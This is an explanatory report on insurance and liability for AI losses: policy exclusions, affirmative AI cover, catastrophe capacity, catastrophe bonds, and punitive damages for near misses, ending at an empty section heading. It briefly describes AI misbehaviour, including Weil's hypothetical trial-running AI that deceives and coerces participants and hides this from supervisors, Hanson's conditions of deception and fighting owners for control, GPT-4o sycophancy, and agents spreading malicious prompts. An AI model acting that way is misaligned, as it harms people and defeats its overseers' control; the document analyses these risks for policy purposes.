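Many businesses that use AI have no insurance policy that mentions it. If a model causes a loss, they will claim on policies they bought for other reasons, often written before generative AI. Silent coverage is cover for AI losses under a policy that neither names nor excludes them. Aon, a large insurance broker, estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk is covered this way, according to Hindustan Times. The estimate leaves out uninsured AI risk, which may be much larger.

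### Which existing policies might pay

Companies usually buy separate policies for different kinds of liability. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) and National Law Review give examples of AI losses that these policies might cover. National Law Review also gives some arguments insurers could use to refuse claims.

| Policy | AI loss it might cover | Why the insurer might refuse |
|---|---|---|
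| General liability | A chatbot's instructions injure a customer or damage a house | The business used the AI deliberately, so the harm was no accident |
| Professional liability, also called errors and omissions | A client loses money because of an AI tool's mistake | The claim is about a product or a regulator's penalty |
| Cyber | An attack on an AI tool exposes private data | The model gave a bad answer, but nobody breached a computer |
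| Directors' and officers' | Shareholders sue because executives exaggerated what the company's AI could do | The claim is really about the company's professional services |

US courts usually interpret unclear wording against the insurer that wrote it, so a policy that doesn't mention a risk tends to favor the customer. Insurers learned this from cyberattacks such as NotPetya, which disabled computers at the drugmaker Merck in 2017. Merck claimed about $1.4bn under property policies that had no clear exclusion for cyberattacks. Its insurers cited an exclusion for acts of war, and a New Jersey appeals court ruled against them in 2023.

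A customer with several policies that might apply can still receive no payout. The engineering firm Arup lost £20m after employees approved a transfer during a video call with deepfakes of their colleagues. According to National Law Review, a fraud like this could count as a crime, a cyber incident or a failure of internal controls, so each insurer could argue that another policy should cover the loss.

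Silent coverage does little to make anyone careful, because an insurer that hasn't asked about AI charges the same premium whichever model its customer uses. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of the underwriters at Lloyd's of London, an insurance marketplace, said their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, but they suggest that underwriters may be too relaxed about AI risk.

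In 2020, Lloyd's began requiring policies to state whether they covered cyber losses. Trout and colleagues want Lloyd's and the UK's insurance regulator to set a similar deadline for AI, by which insurers would have to either cover AI losses explicitly or exclude them.

### What the exclusions remove

By November 2025, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI risks from corporate policies, according to a Financial Times report summarized in The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. The insurers feared billions of dollars in claims, and Aon's Kevin Kalinich was particularly worried that one AI provider's error could cause thousands of claims at once.

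Berkley's "absolute" exclusion is the broadest. According to *The coverage gap*, from the newsletter aicentral, it applies to directors' and officers', professional and fiduciary policies and excludes claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that it also excludes claims over a policyholder's failure to notice that someone else's content came from AI. An accounting firm that relied on a client's AI-written figures might therefore have no cover for the mistake, even if it never used AI itself.

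Other insurers can use standard forms from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which is part of the data company Verisk and writes policy wording for much of the US market. In July 2025, ISO published its generative AI exclusions, all of them optional, for use from January 2026.

The broadest ISO form, CG 40 47, excludes from a general liability policy any bodily injury, property damage, or "personal and advertising injury" that arises out of generative AI. Personal and advertising injury includes libel and some copyright claims over advertisements. CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage from separate cover for products and completed work.

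Suppose a shop's chatbot gives a customer bad instructions for installing a dishwasher, and the customer's kitchen floods. CG 40 47 would exclude the claim, but CG 40 48 would leave it covered. If the shop instead used AI to write an advertisement that libeled a competitor, both forms would exclude the claim.

The words "arising out of" could make these exclusions very broad. Rosanes, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, gives the example of a contractor who uses AI for only one estimate on a job. If the estimate contributes to an accident, the exclusion might apply to the whole claim. Hunton's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* advises businesses to ask for wording that requires more than an incidental link to AI. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that no leading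 case yet showed how courts would read these clauses.

It's also unclear how well an exclusion for generative AI applies to agents. If an agent deletes a hospital's records, an insurer could argue that the exclusion applies because the agent's commands came from a generative model. But Verisk is considering separate exclusions for agents, which suggests that insurers may not want to rely on that argument.

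An exclusion may also apply to mistakes a business has already made. General liability policies usually cover injuries that happen during the policy year, even if the victim sues later, so an exclusion added in 2026 wouldn't affect an injury in 2025. Professional, cyber and directors' policies usually cover claims made during the policy year. If an insurer adds an exclusion to one of these in 2026, a business could lose cover for an AI error it made in 2025 but hears about only after renewal.

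ISO also introduced an optional exclusion for punitive damages around the same time, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2025). A business whose policy has this exclusion would have to pay any punitive award itself, even if the policy covered the victim's actual loss.

### Exclusions on file and exclusions in use

Trades Coverage, a company that sells insurance to contractors, counted 4,078 state records of generative AI exclusions up to 31 July 2026. Rosanes reports that 2,369 of them were already in force. The records came from the District of Columbia and every state except Minnesota. There had been none in mid-2025, and monthly filings peaked at 413 in February 2026.

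These figures count filings. US insurers generally have to file their wording with each state before using it, so a company that operates nationally can produce dozens of records for a single form. A form in force is one the insurer may attach to policies, and the figures don't show how many policies, if any, include it.

AIG told regulators that it had "no plans to implement" the AI exclusions it had requested, and its spokesman told the Wall Street Journal that it automatically adopts ISO's standard forms. Chubb also has the option to use the forms. Joe Lam, who helped write them for Verisk, said in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them.

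McMullin expects rapid adoption. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported in November that exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional policies. That autumn, the law firm Hunton described their rollout as limited and thought businesses should worry more about older exclusions that don't mention AI. For example, a professional policy might exclude bodily injury, so it wouldn't cover a claim from a patient hurt by a medical chatbot's advice.

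The number of filings could also understate the use of exclusions, because it leaves out most "non-admitted" insurers, which take on unusual risks and don't need state approval for their policy wording. A large AI developer might need one of these insurers.

Competition could discourage insurers from using the exclusions. In October 2026, Nick Studer, who runs the insurance brokerage arm of Marsh, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and would lead to more disputes. He said Marsh, the world's biggest insurance broker, would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposed AI exclusions. But he accepted that AI agents and autonomous decisions created some new risks that the industry would have to manage together.

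Lam defends exclusions by arguing that an insurer that can't exclude one unfamiliar risk may refuse to cover the business at all. That may be true of a startup selling AI agents, but it's less convincing for a bakery that uses a chatbot to write its menus, because insurers would probably still want to cover the bakery's other risks.

### Whether exclusions make anyone more careful

An exclusion can improve a business's incentives if the business could pay for the loss itself. Suppose a firm's AI tool has a 2% chance each year of causing a $1m loss, and checking the tool's work would cost $5,000 a year and halve that chance. The checks would prevent $10,000 of expected loss a year. Under silent coverage, that saving goes to the insurer, so the firm has no reason to pay for the checks. With an exclusion, a firm with $1m in assets saves the $10,000 itself, so it runs the checks. But a firm with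 only $300,000 in assets would save just $3,000, so it wouldn't run them. Explicit AI cover could give both firms a reason to run the checks, and still pay the victim, if the insurer took $10,000 off the premium for firms that ran them.

Exclusions on deployers' policies could also leave developers paying for more of the harm their models cause, though only if victims can prove a claim against them. In the earlier example of the factory explosion, the model's error did $200m of damage to neighbors, and the manufacturer that used the model had $30m left. If the manufacturer also had $100m of general liability cover, neighbors who sued it could collect from its insurer. With CG 40 47 on the policy, the insurer might pay nothing, and the neighbors would have more reason to pursue the developer. The developer's right to reimbursement from the manufacturer would also be worth less.

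### Policies that name AI

Some insurers sell policies that expressly cover AI losses, known as affirmative coverage. Munich Re was selling them before ChatGPT's release. In 2023, the Canadian startup Armilla began offering reinsurer-backed warranties on the performance of AI models, and in 2025 it added liability cover through Lloyd's.

| Provider | Who buys the cover | What triggers payment | Limit or main restriction |
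|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | Companies that sell or use AI models | Errors by the model | Up to $50m |
| Armilla | Businesses that use AI tools such as chatbots | A claim caused by the tool performing worse than expected | An isolated mistake may not be enough |
| HSB, part of Munich Re | Small and medium businesses | Injury from AI-controlled equipment, property damage from AI-written instructions, or advertising injury from AI content | Not designed for large developers |
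| QBE | Companies that must comply with the EU AI Act | A fine under the Act | The company must show that it followed the Act's governance rules |

Two startups connected with Lloyd's also specialize in AI risk. AIUC, co-founded by former Anthropic employee Rune Kvist, focuses on AI agents. Testudo is based in the UK.

HSB launched its product in March 2026. Its example claims include one over a floor made slippery by a faulty AI-managed ventilation system and one over an AI-made brochure that copies someone else's work. The product covers the same three kinds of loss that CG 40 47 excludes, so a small business could use it to buy back some of the cover it had lost. But Trades Coverage found no standalone policy from a state-regulated insurer that would restore this cover for contractors. By contrast, businesses could already buy separate cyber insurance when insurers began excluding cyber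 losses from general liability policies.

Affirmative policies also have gaps. Hunton describes some that cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose. A business that switched to a newer model mid-year might lose its cover without realizing it. Other policies exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain. Taken literally, that could exclude every large language model, since even developers can't fully explain how their models reach an answer.

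Hunton also found that policies define AI differently. One definition refers to systems that pursue "human-defined objectives", so an insurer might refuse to pay for losses caused by an agent that adopted a goal nobody gave it. Businesses would most want cover for that kind of failure, because they can do little to anticipate it.

Most of these products cover everyday errors by businesses that use AI. If a chatbot answered 95% of questions correctly when the insurer tested it, then fell to 85% and its owner was sued as a result, a policy based on performance could pay. But such a policy might not pay when an agent breaks into a stranger's computer, because the agent may be performing better than expected. A policy that lists the models it covers wouldn't help much either if the break-in came from an unreleased model, like one of those that attacked Hugging Face.

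The lawsuits behind the demand for AI insurance are mostly ordinary commercial disputes too. AI-related lawsuits rose by 137% between 2024 and 2025, according to a study by Gallagher, another broker, cited in Insurance Journal. Patent and copyright claims together made up about 23% of the cases. Better records of such disputes would help insurers price a company's use of AI, but would be of little use in estimating the risk of an engineered pandemic.

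### What frontier developers have bought

AI companies hold ordinary business insurance, including general liability and cyber policies, according to brokers cited by Hindustan Times. Specialist insurers, who have an interest in selling more cover, estimate that the largest companies' potential liabilities run to tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. The policies that developers are known to have bought cover far less than that.

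The best public figure for an AI developer's cover is OpenAI's. In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that the company had secured up to $300m of cover for emerging AI risks with Aon's help, according to Liberal.gr's *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη πιέζει τους τεχνολογικούς κολοσσούς να «οχυρωθούν»*. The figure came from an unnamed source, and OpenAI may have bought more since. The $300m is a fifth of the $1.5bn that Anthropic agreed to pay authors that year, and would cover 0.03% of a $1tn catastrophe.

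With so little at stake, an insurer has little reason to demand expensive precautions. If a disaster that would use up the whole $300m had a 0.1% chance of happening each year, halving that chance would cut the insurer's expected losses by only $150,000 a year. The insurer might still insist on cheaper measures, especially if they also prevented smaller accidents.

Developers may also want a small policy to reassure regulators and investors. Hindustan Times reports that insurers sell specialty policies to major AI companies partly for this purpose, because a policy shows that an outside company has examined the risk and accepted some of it. This is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because an insurer with a $50m limit could make a good profit from covering ordinary claims without forming any view on whether a model might cause $1tn of damage.

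OpenAI has also considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims, and has discussed forming a captive, an insurance company owned by the firm it insures. OpenAI would pay premiums to the captive, which would hold the money for future claims and could buy reinsurance from outside companies. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for risks such as cyberattacks.

Without reinsurance, a captive insurer doesn't transfer risk outside the company's group. If OpenAI put $2bn into a captive and a victim won $2bn, the money would come from the OpenAI group. OpenAI would keep its incentive to avoid the harm, but no independent underwriter would have to approve its precautions. A captive could help victims if its rules kept OpenAI from spending the money on other things, such as chips. Any damages exceeding the captive's funds and OpenAI's other assets combined would still go unpaid.

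Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its insurance may not be enough if criminals misuse its models, the models themselves behave harmfully, or customers use them in high-risk settings, according to National Law Review. It describes the market for AI insurance as "nascent and evolving" and says it may be unable to buy some cover "on commercially reasonable terms, or at all". In its summary of risks, it says its contractual protections may also be insufficient, as International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reported.

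Companies have a legal reason to include warnings like these, since shareholders can sue over risks a prospectus left out. The warnings don't show that any insurer has turned Anthropic down, and the passages these outlets quoted don't include the amount of cover it has. But the warnings are consistent with what insurers report. George Lewin-Smith, Testudo's chief executive, said the biggest AI companies were willing to buy billions of dollars of cover and could afford the premiums, but that cover on that scale doesn't exist.

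Trout and colleagues think insurers could provide billions of dollars of AI cover to a single company by 2030 if they cooperate on testing, standards and incident data. The cover would be arranged as a tower, in which one policy pays the first part of a loss and others take over as the loss grows. Trout and colleagues are considering businesses' use of AI agents, and they don't expect ordinary towers to cover catastrophes such as an AI-assisted biological attack or the collapse of critical infrastructure.

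## Why insurers run out of capacity for catastrophes

The largest AI developers can afford far more insurance than anyone will sell them. Insurers' capacity depends partly on how much money they have and partly on whether their customers suffer losses at different times.

### How pooling works and why it fails

Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies of $50m each, and each customer has a 1% chance a year of a full loss. On average, ten customers claim each year and the insurer pays $500m. If the losses are independent, the total stays fairly close to that average, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of about $157m. Suppose instead that all 1,000 customers depend on one AI model, and a single failure in it triggers every policy. The insurer still pays $500m a year on average, but it now has a 99% chance of paying nothing and a 1% chance of paying $50bn.

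To survive a bad year, an insurer must hold capital, which is money beyond what it expects to pay in claims. EU rules are meant to ensure that insurers hold enough to survive all but the worst year in 200. Each row of the table has $50bn of total cover and an average loss of $500m a year. If losses are independent, the worst year in 200 would produce around 19 claims, or $950m. If a shared failure can trigger every policy at once, that year would produce claims for the full $50bn. Investors want a return on the capital they provide, which the table assumes is 10% a year.

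| Policies sold | Standard deviation | Loss the insurer must be able to survive | Yearly price needed, as a share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 of $50m, independent | $157m | $950m | 1.1% |
| 1,000 of $50m, all triggered together | $5bn | $50bn | 10.9% |
| Five of $10bn, independent | $2.2bn | $10bn | 2.9% |

An insurer that covered frontier developers directly would be in a position like the one in the last row. Even if the developers' losses were independent, there are so few developers that one claim would cost as much as 20 years of average losses.

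Most real losses are neither independent nor perfectly linked. If σ is the standard deviation of the loss on one policy, n the number of policies and ρ the correlation between any two of them, the standard deviation of the total is

σ √(n + n(n − 1)ρ)

In the example, σ is about $5m. A correlation of only 0.05 raises the standard deviation of the total from $157m to $1.1bn. Selling more policies then hardly reduces the risk per policy. Growing from 1,000 policies to 10,000 would lower the standard deviation per policy by less than 1%, compared with 68% if losses were independent.

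### What could trigger many claims at once

Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models behind more than 80% of AI deployments. If the 1,000 customers in the example followed that pattern and the three companies had equal shares, a failure at one company could trigger about 270 policies and cost the insurer $13bn. OpenAI introduced a shared flaw in 2025 with an update intended to make GPT-4o more agreeable. The update made the model sycophantic, and OpenAI withdrew it about a week later.

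Many businesses keep another provider's model ready in case their main one stops working. A backup limits the damage from an outage, but not the damage from a model that has already given thousands of people dangerous advice.

Customers who use different models can still have losses at the same time. Three cloud companies provide about 60% of the computing that AI agents run on. Researchers have also demonstrated malicious prompts that spread from one agent to another, though no such attack has yet caused a major loss. A court ruling could also increase claims on thousands of policies at once, as unexpected changes in liability law did in the 1980s, when the US market for liability insurance nearly collapsed.

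Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi-billion dollar risks emerge* reports that Kevin Kalinich of Aon said insurers could absorb a loss of $400m or $500m if only one company's agent was faulty, but he fears that one provider's error could lead to thousands of claims. Chubb has agreed to cover some AI incidents but excludes any event that could cause widespread losses, an exclusion that keeps the insurer solvent by leaving customers without cover in a catastrophe.

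### How much money insurers have

Trout estimates that one company can get at most about $20bn of cover, assuming it combines several policies worth billions each. US property and casualty insurers, which cover most business risks, had a combined surplus of assets over liabilities of about $1.1tn in 2023. Aon estimated that reinsurers worldwide had about $715bn of capital at the end of 2024.

Most of this money already backs other policies. Trout roughly estimates that the limits on all US property and casualty policies total $30tn to $45tn, so each dollar of surplus supports about $27 to $41 of cover. Insurers can promise this much because their customers' houses don't all burn down in the same year. Paying for a $1tn AI catastrophe would use up nearly all the surplus that also protects those houses. Insurers' investments would probably lose value at the same time, because AI companies make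 up so much of the stock market.

Insurers' capacity is limited even for familiar risks. They have long insured buildings and equipment, but S&P Global expects that they will lack the capacity to fully cover the largest data centers.

Trout asked insurers what would happen if the law required developers to insure against catastrophes. Based on their answers, he expects a few major insurers might offer up to a few hundred million dollars of cover, at a yearly price of 6–10% of the limit. He expects supply to fail much above $500m. A $500m policy would therefore cost $30m to $50m a year, if a developer could get one. By comparison, cyber insurance typically costs 0.05–0.5% of the limit, and professional cover for technology companies costs 0.3–3%.

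Insurers could charge a premium of 10% even if they expected a full loss far less often than once every ten years, because the premium has to cover the cost of capital as well as expected claims. In the table, the price is 10.9% when all the policies have losses at the same time, although the chance of a loss is only 1%.

An insurer with a $500m limit would lose the same amount in a $1tn disaster as in a $500m one. It would therefore have no financial reason to require the shutdown system in the earlier example, which reduced the damage from $1tn to $200bn.

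### Pricing a loss that has never happened

Insurers usually base prices on past claims. When a risk is new but each loss is small, they can sell limited policies and adjust the price as claims arrive. They can't do this with catastrophes, because the first claim might bankrupt them.

Insurers estimate catastrophe losses using models of how a disaster would unfold. A hurricane model simulates thousands of storms, estimates the damage to each insured building and applies the terms of each policy. An insurer might do something similar for a flaw in an AI model that 300 of its customers use. If half of them had claims averaging $20m, the insurer would pay $3bn. A 0.5% chance of this each year would add $15m to the insurer's average yearly loss.

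After modeling many such scenarios, the insurer can calculate its probable maximum loss, the amount that its losses have only a small chance of exceeding in a year, often 1 in 100 or 1 in 250. The insurer then decides whether it has enough capital and reinsurance to survive that loss.

With AI, most of the numbers in such a model would be guesses. If anywhere from 10% to 90% of the 300 customers could have claims, the loss could range from $600m to $5.4bn. Estimates for cyber catastrophes, which insurers have studied for longer, range from about $24bn in insured US losses to $1.1tn in US economic losses over five years. Trout thinks much of that gap comes from the studies measuring different things.

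Insurers charge extra, called an ambiguity loading, when they don't trust their estimate of a probability. Suppose one expert puts the annual chance of a $100m loss at 0.1% and another puts it at 2%. The average of the two would justify a premium of $1.05m, but a cautious insurer might charge $2m, before adding the cost of capital. Howard Kunreuther, Robin Hogarth and Jacqueline Meszaros surveyed underwriters in the early 1990s and found that they wanted higher premiums when a probability was ambiguous.

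Better data would reduce some of this uncertainty. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes a federal database of AI incidents to show how often losses happen and how large they are. The database would help insurers price common errors, but it would contain no catastrophes until one happened. Records of near misses would be more useful for pricing catastrophes, though developers have little reason to volunteer them.

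Insurers also can't freely test some of the most capable models. Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, warned that Anthropic's decision to give only selected partners access to its Mythos model made the risk harder to price, according to Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026). Anthropic could give its own insurer access, but an insurer covering thousands of other businesses against an attack that used such a model would have no similar way to examine it.

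### How insurers priced earlier disasters

Trout examined how insurers priced four kinds of catastrophe. Nuclear accidents are his best example of success. Researchers worked out from the premiums in 1981 that insurers expected about one serious accident in every 400 years of reactor operation, while a government-commissioned study had estimated one in every 20,000. A 1992 review of actual accidents found that the insurers' estimate was more accurate.

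Life insurers coped fairly well with COVID-19 because they already included pandemics in their models and held capital for them. But insurers that sold business interruption insurance hadn't expected long lockdowns. Many believed their policies excluded pandemics, then lost in court.

Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, US insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them about $32.5bn, and many then excluded terrorism or raised prices sharply. Chicago's O'Hare airport had been paying $125,000 a year for $750m of cover. Afterwards it paid $6.9m for $150m, more than 275 times as much per dollar of cover.

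Trout also blames the pandemic for cyber insurers' unexpected losses in 2020 and 2021, when criminals exploited the sudden move to remote work. Otherwise, he thinks insurers have priced large attacks fairly well.

He concludes that insurers are fairly good at pricing "known unknowns", dangers they recognize but can't measure precisely. They do badly with "unknown unknowns", dangers they haven't considered at all, though he notes that governments and markets didn't foresee September 11 or the long lockdowns either. He therefore wants insurers to search systematically for new threats, since even a rough model is better than leaving a danger out.

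This distinction is easier to make after a disaster than before it. Insurers knew about terrorism before 2001, because a truck bomb had damaged the World Trade Center in 1993, and they knew about pandemics before 2020. In both cases, they had failed to work out how large the losses could be and which of their policies would have to pay. Insurers could make the same mistake with AI. They can already name engineered pandemics and attacks on power grids as dangers, but most AI cover is still "silent", meaning that policies neither explicitly include nor exclude losses caused by AI.

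Cover was also limited in the successful cases. Nuclear insurers pay only up to a cap, and after inflation they offer little more cover than in 1957. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers. Trout and colleagues put the US losses in the tens of billions of dollars, but early estimates of the insured losses were only $400m to $1.5bn. Insurers can therefore profit from covering a catastrophic risk while paying for only a small part of the catastrophe.

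### Catastrophe bonds

Outside investors could provide more capacity by buying catastrophe bonds. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* explains how an AI developer could issue one. The developer sets up a separate company, which sells the bonds and keeps investors' money in safe assets. The developer pays the investors a regular "coupon", much like an insurance premium. If the bond expires without an event that meets its definition of a catastrophe, the investors get their money back. If such an event happens, some or all of their money goes toward the losses instead.

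The money behind a catastrophe bond is set aside before any catastrophe happens, so the payout doesn't depend on an insurer staying solvent. But this makes the bonds expensive, because a $10bn bond ties up $10bn. An insurer that supports $27 to $41 of cover with each dollar of surplus needs only about $240m to $370m to provide the same cover. Trout and colleagues say catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market. The catastrophe bond market was worth a little over $50bn in 2025, and most of it covered storms and earthquakes.

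Investors like catastrophe bonds partly because a hurricane seldom affects the rest of their investments. An AI catastrophe probably would, since it could make AI companies' shares collapse. Investors would want a higher coupon to accept that risk.

Investors would also know less than the developer about how dangerous its models were. Suppose one developer has a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year and another has a 5% chance. Investors who can't tell them apart might ask both for 3%. The safer developer would pay three times the fair price for its risk, so it might not issue a bond. If it didn't, investors would realize that only the more dangerous developer was left and ask for 5%. The Geneva Association, an insurance research group, lists this knowledge gap among the main obstacles to insuring generative AI in general. AI Frontiers suggests that regulators could make the bonds compulsory,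 which would keep the safer developer in the market but still overcharge it.

Investors and developers would also have to agree on what triggers a catastrophe bond's payment. Many of these bonds use a measurement that neither side controls, such as wind speed. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* explains that scores from AI evaluations make poor triggers because they depend on the test, the evaluator and the version of the model. A bond could instead use the number of deaths or the total insured loss, but someone would then have to establish that the developer's model caused the harm. That could take years if a criminal had used the model to make a virus.

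Trout and colleagues conclude that catastrophe bonds can't replace standards, audits and underwriting, because someone still has to assess the risk before investors will buy the bonds.

### Whether insurers could offer billions by 2030

AI policies now typically have limits in the tens of millions of dollars. Trout and colleagues predict cover in the billions by 2030, which would require limits to grow roughly a hundredfold in four years. Insurers would have to cooperate on testing, standards and incident data, though they have often preferred to keep incident data from their competitors. They would also have to learn which providers their customers depend on, to see how many claims one failure would trigger. Pooling risk could work for the businesses the prediction covers, because there are so many of them, but only if insurers exclude failures by the companies supplying the models.

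There is some evidence that ordinary AI losses are becoming easier to insure. According to AIUC's analysis of public data, AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while use grew by about 350% a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80% over that period, though Trout and colleagues consider the data too noisy for strong conclusions. They also think the worst incidents are becoming more severe, which could increase the capital insurers need even if incidents become rarer.

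Like Trout, other contributors would benefit if the prediction encouraged companies to buy AI insurance. Several co-authors also work for AIUC, and others work for the insurers QBE and Generali, the broker Aon and the risk modeler Moody's. Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI contributed too, and their companies could sell more to businesses that had insurance. The contributors also include academics and policy researchers. Not every contributor endorses every claim.

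Even if the prediction is right, a $5bn policy would cover only 0.5% of a $1tn catastrophe. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to provide limited cover for AI disasters costing less than $50bn and almost none for larger ones.

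## Punitive damages for near misses

If neither a developer nor its insurers could pay for a $1tn catastrophe, courts couldn't make the developer bear that cost afterwards. Weil would charge for the risk earlier by adding punitive damages to what the developer owes the victims of a near miss.

Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its human supervisors. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1tn, an expected loss of $2bn. Each participant would receive $20m in punitive damages on top of the $100,000. He reasons that the system happened to fail in a way that people could notice and survive, but the people who deployed it couldn't have counted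 on that.

### How large the award has to be

An award of $2bn is too small unless a successful lawsuit is certain. If the chance of one is 10%, the developer expects to pay only $200m for a $2bn risk, so the award needs the same kind of increase that Shavell recommends when injurers often escape paying.

Let p be the yearly chance of a catastrophe, L its cost, A the developer's reachable assets and q the yearly chance that victims of a near miss sue and win. The part of the catastrophe that nobody can collect is L − A. For the developer to bear the expected cost of that part, its expected punitive payment, q times the award D, must equal p(L − A). The award is therefore

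D = p(L − A) / q

The developer in the earlier example has $150bn and a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1tn of harm. Nobody could collect $850bn of that, so the expected uncollectable loss is $850m a year. The table shows the award for different values of q if the near miss itself does $50m of harm.

| Yearly chance of a successful near-miss suit | Award needed | Multiple of the $50m harm | Punitive damages the developer expects to pay each year |
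|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $8.5bn | 170 | $850m |
| 1% | $85bn | 1,700 | $850m |
| 0.1% | $850bn | 17,000 | At most $150m, because it has only $150bn |

With a 10% chance of a suit, the developer would now buy the $400m precaution that halves the chance of catastrophe. Without punitive damages, the precaution would save it only $75m a year. With them, it saves another $425m in expected damages, for a total of $500m, which equals the precaution's value to society. But if the chance of a suit is below about 0.6% a year, the award exceeds everything the developer has, and the incentive weakens again.

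Punitive damages are harder to use for extinction risk. In Weil's earlier example, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is an expected loss of $80bn. If the developer had a 10% chance of losing a near-miss suit, the award would have to be $800bn to cover that loss. A developer with $150bn could pay the necessary award only if its chance of losing such a suit were better than even. Existing law could also set damages too low. Weil told AXRP that because damages for death mostly compensate survivors, a strictly logical court would value a quick and painless extinction at zero, though he doesn't expect a court to go that far.

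Courts would also have to decide which losses are too large to collect. Weil would start with a low threshold and let developers prove they could pay more. If the developer in the example bought another $100bn of insurance, the uncollectable loss would fall to $750bn and the award to $7.5bn.

### Which victims would receive it

One system may injure many people in different ways, and only some of those injuries say much about the risk of a catastrophe. Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for one victim's punitive award, S:

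S = N × (Cₚ / Cₜ) × (Eₚ / Eₐ)

N is the expected loss from catastrophes for which nobody could collect damages. Cₚ is the victim's compensatory damages, and Cₜ is the total compensable harm expected from the developer's conduct. Eₚ is the elasticity between the victim's kind of injury and the risk of catastrophe, which is 1 if precautions that halve the injuries also halve the risk. Eₐ is the average elasticity across all the compensable harms.

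Suppose N is $2bn and a system is certain to do $10m of harm by deceiving people and $10m by making arithmetic mistakes. Precautions against deception also reduce the risk of catastrophe, with an elasticity of 1. Better arithmetic does not affect that risk, so its elasticity is 0 and the average is 0.5. Deception accounts for half the harm and has twice the average elasticity, so the people deceived would share punitive damages of $2bn × ½ × 2 = $2bn. The victims of the arithmetic mistakes would receive only compensation.

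If Cₜ is the harm expected in advance, the formula accounts for the chance that no near miss happens. But Weil also suggests that a court could use the harm the system actually did, which would leave that chance out. In the clinical trial, with a 10% chance of $10m in harm, the expected harm is $1m and the total award should be $20bn. Using the actual $10m gives the $2bn in his example.

The elasticity condition matters because juries will measure N badly. If a jury could measure N exactly, it would lower the award whenever a developer had taken a precaution that made a catastrophe less likely, even if that precaution prevented no small accidents. If juries instead award roughly the same amount after every incident, developers can save money only by having fewer incidents. That lowers the risk of catastrophe only if the precautions that prevent small accidents also prevent catastrophes.

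### Hanson's checklist

The economist Robin Hanson had proposed a simpler rule in *Foom Liability* (Hanson, 2023). "Foom" is a nickname for a scenario in which an AI system improves itself so quickly that it escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. Hanson thinks this unlikely soon, but wants a policy that would help a lot if the danger is real and cost little if it isn't. The scenario needs so many things to go wrong together that he expects many near misses for every disaster. He would make owners strictly liable for certain harms involving AI, require them to insure, and set damages at

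D = (M + H) × Fᴺ

H is the victims' loss, and legislators would choose M, which is above zero, and F, which is above one. N here counts how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm:

- the system was improving itself
- it was acting as an agent
- it had a wide range of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
- its owners monitored it negligently
- its values had changed greatly
- it fought its owners for control of itself
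- it stole other people's property

With M at $10m and F at 2, a $50m harm costs the developer $60m if none of the conditions applies, $960m if four apply and about $15bn if all eight apply. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known believers in the foom scenario, said he could see the rule helping if governments enforced it worldwide.

Under Hanson's rule, a jury doesn't have to estimate the chance of extinction. Weil objects that the formula is arbitrary, gives every condition equal weight and treats matters of degree as yes-or-no questions. A jury would still have to decide whether a system that helped write its successor's code was "improving itself", and if F were 2, a yes would double the damages. Weil would accept a fixed formula in a statute if someone could find one that tracked the real risk and used numbers a jury could estimate.

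Hanson and Weil would both limit how much of the money goes to victims. Hanson would pay part of it to a "much more diffuse recipient", and Weil has suggested an AI safety fund. The developer would pay the same amount either way, but people would have less reason to hope for an accident that pays each victim $20m. Oregon already takes 70% of punitive awards for public purposes.

### Malice and recklessness

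US courts generally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, not ordinary negligence. Ramakrishnan thinks some developers could meet this standard. A company that released a model despite knowing of a highly significant risk might owe punitive damages, and one that told the jury it had no way to reduce the danger would risk having to pay them.

Economists have long argued that punitive damages shouldn't require egregious conduct, because a defendant that usually escapes liability has too little reason to be careful even if it meant no harm. Calandrillo (2012) would impose them in such cases. Weil agrees, but points out that courts didn't adopt a similar argument by Polinsky and Shavell. Many judges see punitive damages as a way to express society's disapproval, which makes little sense against a company that did nothing outrageous. Weil notes that criminal law punishes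 attempted murder more severely than an assault that causes the same injury, but that difference depends on what the attacker intended.

A state legislature could drop the requirement for AI alone, but a court would find it hard to justify an exception for one industry. Weil admits that legislatures almost never make it easier to sue, but thinks they might if they were already considering a ban on training more powerful models. He was still advocating these damages in a February talk advertised by Harvard College (2026). Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill, would make frontier developers strictly liable when they cause a catastrophe. That would help victims win their case but wouldn't make the developer better able to pay.

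### What the Constitution allows

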